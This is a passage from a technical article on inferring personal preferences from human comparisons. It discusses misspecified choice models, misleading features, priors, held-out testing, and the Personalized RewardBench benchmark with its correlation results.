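The system then starts writing short answers for her and leaves out the sources to save space. When she chooses between one of these and a longer answer with sources, the model gives the short one a 0.79 probability of being picked, but she picks the long one every time. More comparisons of the original kind would have made this worse. If she had answered 200 and split them in the same proportion, the odds in favor of the wrong hypothesis would have exceeded 10¹⁶ to 1.

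The correct hypothesis, "wants sources", would have won easily if the model had included it. Suppose it gives the answer with sources a probability of 0.95. After the same 20 comparisons, it leads "likes short answers" by about 8,000 to 1, so it would still win if its prior were a thousand times smaller. Most of this lead comes from the four times she picked the longer answer, which a model based only on length treats as mistakes. Those four choices favour "wants sources" by 509 to 1, while the other sixteen together favour it by 16 to 1.

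Pukdee and colleagues describe what happens in general when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. With enough data, fitting it gives the reward function whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, averaged over the pairs people compared, so the result depends on which pairs those were. Suppose someone has circular preferences and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.9. If she compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every option the same reward. If she never compares A and C, the model fits her other answers perfectly and predicts that she would pick A over C with probability 0.99, when the true probability is 0.1.

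In 2022 Jeremy Tien and colleagues studied misleading features in simulated control tasks. Their reward models predicted new comparisons with very little error, but the robots trained on them often behaved badly. Features that were correlated with the real goal but not part of it made this worse, and so did noisy answers. Training a robot to get high scores from a wrong reward model also leads it into situations unlike the ones people compared, where the misleading feature may no longer go with the real goal. This also happened in the example, when the system left out the sources.

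### Small errors about how people choose

A system can have the right features and still have the wrong model of how someone's choices depend on them. In the earlier hallway example, with a kitchen three moves to the left and a lab one move to the right, the model assumed that each move reduces a reward's value by 10%. Under that assumption, someone who valued both rooms at 1 would turn left 42% of the time.

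Suppose she is less patient, and each move reduces the value by 40%. If the kitchen is worth 2 to her and the lab 1, turning left is worth 2 × 0.6³, or 0.43, and turning right is worth 0.6. She again turns left 42% of the time. A system that assumes she is patient will conclude that she values the rooms about equally, however long it watches her in this hallway.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how far such errors can go. They prove that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof uses an artificial person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under further assumptions, they prove a reassuring limit:

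average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The number c measures how sharply the choices distinguish different rewards. The main assumption is roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it never becomes attractive again. The assumption holds for many natural biases, though Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails.

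They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's location. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-perfect piloting would infer the wrong location. The error in the inferred location fell as the researchers changed the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot to one that imitated these players. This is encouraging, but the program had to infer only one number.

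Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between two reward functions, which is a poor guide to whether it is safe to act on the wrong one. Multiplying every reward by 100 greatly changes the numbers but not what the person wants. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost equal, but one encourages an action and the other discourages it. Skalse and Abate instead measure how differently two reward functions rank possible behaviours. By this measure, very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the reward.

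The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to, because Skalse and Abate require a model to work for every reward function under consideration, while Hong and colleagues' limit applies to the average error under favourable conditions. Neither paper shows how large the error usually is for real people.

We can sometimes learn more about a person's preferences when she is biased than when she is rational, provided we model the bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole with a different reward on each side. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are worth, so we learn nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so if we know she is an optimist, we can infer from her choice which reward she prefers.

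To learn from comparisons, we need to know how reliable a person's answers are, though not how she plans. Suppose she picks the shorter text three times and the longer one twice. If we assume that people pick what they prefer 95% of the time, the odds that she likes short texts are 19 to 1. If they really do so only 70% of the time, the odds are 2.3 to 1.

### Why a strong prior raises the stakes

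A handful of comparisons is enough only if the prior already gives most reward functions very little probability. If the true reward function is one of these, the same few comparisons have to provide enough evidence to overcome the prior.

Suppose 99% of earlier readers liked short answers and 1% liked long ones, and in each comparison a reader picks the length they like 80% of the time. Before any comparisons, the system's guess is right for about 99 new readers in 100. When a reader likes long answers, each choice she makes multiplies the odds that she likes them by about 2.3 on average, so the system needs about six choices to give that a probability of 50%. If only one earlier reader in 10,000 had liked long answers, it would need about eleven. If the prior gives her preference a probability of zero, no number of choices will help.

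This problem barely lowers average accuracy across people, because it affects the few whose tastes are rare in the training population. A weak prior isn't always safer, since examples in a prompt can shift a flexible reward model towards harmful preferences.

The system's confidence also keeps it from asking more questions. After the 20 comparisons about length and sources, one more question of the same kind has an expected information gain of less than 0.01 bits. A system that stops when its questions are no longer informative would stop there, with the wrong answer. Information gain measures only how well a question separates the hypotheses on the list.

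### Leaving room for other explanations

One remedy, as in the app-screen example, is to add a "none of these" hypothesis that gives every choice a probability of 0.5. Suppose the list contains only "likes short answers" and "likes long answers". After 20 comparisons split 16 to 4, the odds favor the first by about 17 million to 1. If the short answers then stop including sources, the reader picks the longer one every time. After 12 of these choices the two hypotheses are equally probable, and with any more the system favors "likes long answers", which is also wrong. If the list also includes "none of these" at an equal prior, it becomes the most probable hypothesis after five such choices, and the system can ask her an open question.

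However, the first 20 comparisons count against the new hypothesis by 47 to 1, so adding it shortens the failure but doesn't prevent it. In 2018 Andreea Bobu and colleagues used a related idea in a robot arm that people corrected by pushing it. If none of the robot's hypotheses explained a push well, the robot learned less from it. This reduced mistaken learning when people were correcting something the robot had no feature for. The method wouldn't have detected the reader's preference for sources, because "likes short answers" explained her choices quite well.

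A prior with heavier tails makes it easier to learn about unusual people. In the laptop example, battery life added 1.0 to a laptop's reward on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across respondents. Suppose instead that 90% of people follow that distribution, and the other 10% follow one with the same average but a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how this changes the estimate for one respondent.

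| Estimate from her answers alone | Standard error | Estimate with the original prior | Estimate with heavier tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 0.25 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

The heavier tails change the estimate little when her answers are only somewhat unusual, and a lot when they are extreme, so they preserve most of the prior's benefit for ordinary people. But a few careless replies can also look extreme, and the new prior would let them shift the estimate more. Heavier tails also don't help with a missing feature, because they widen the range only of weights already in the model.

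Developers can also test the model on comparisons they held back. This exposes a model that has memorised its training comparisons, but it may not expose a misleading feature. If we hold back five of the reader's 20 comparisons, "likes short answers" should predict about four of them correctly, the same rate as for the rest. Tien and colleagues' reward models also passed this kind of test.

The test needs pairs that set a short answer without sources against a longer one with them. If we show the reader three such pairs, she picks the longer answer all three times. The model gave that result a probability of about 1%, so three well-chosen questions reveal an error that 200 ordinary ones would not have revealed. But somebody first has to suspect that sources matter, and robots that ask about unclear features can ask only about features on their list. The best clue is probably the reader's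 exceptions, the four longer answers she picked. A person or a language model could notice that they all have sources.

### Do simulated users choose as people do?

Tests with simulated users rarely reveal these errors, because the simulated users usually choose by the formula the method assumes, based on features it includes. The true hypothesis is then among those the method considers. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that data from real people differ detectably from data generated by the standard models.

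Both Lee and colleagues' method and *FSPO* gained more from personalisation with simulated users than with real people, though differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test that comes closer to real people. It has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote two answers to each question, one covering these points and one avoiding them. A reward model has to pick the answer that covers them. Without any information about the user, the best result in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%. Given the list of points, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1%.

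Ma and colleagues attribute most of this gap to personal preferences that general reward models can't predict. But human annotators rated the first kind of answer about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the second kind about 4.4, so a model can do better than chance by picking the more helpful answer. Simple programs that used only style, such as sentence length and common function words, also reached 61% to 65% accuracy.

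The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test how well a method learns from a few comparisons. Ma and colleagues had to adapt variational preference learning and PAL to work from descriptions of users instead of their comparisons. PAL then scored about 50%, but this is weak evidence of how well it would do with the data it was designed for.

They also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They used each of six reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and then to train that language model. Another language model judged the results against the users' lists. The table ranks the six reward models.

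| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Choosing among 16 responses | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 2nd | 5th | 4th |
| Skywork, 1 billion | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 4th | 4th | 5th |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 5th | 6th | 6th |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 6th | 2nd | 2nd |

The benchmark identified the best model, but the one it ranked last came second in both practical tests. The rank correlations are 0.26 and 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. A random ordering of six models would match or beat the first correlation about a third of the time and the second about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues point out that each model's accuracy has a narrow margin of error, but this doesn't make up for having only six models. Personal benchmarks based on Chatbot Arena and PRISM did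 worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But Ma and colleagues had designed those pairs to differ sharply on the listed points, and ordinary responses are probably harder to tell apart. The annotators also used the same lists as the judge. The people who asked the questions never saw the answers, so the benchmark doesn't show which they would have chosen.
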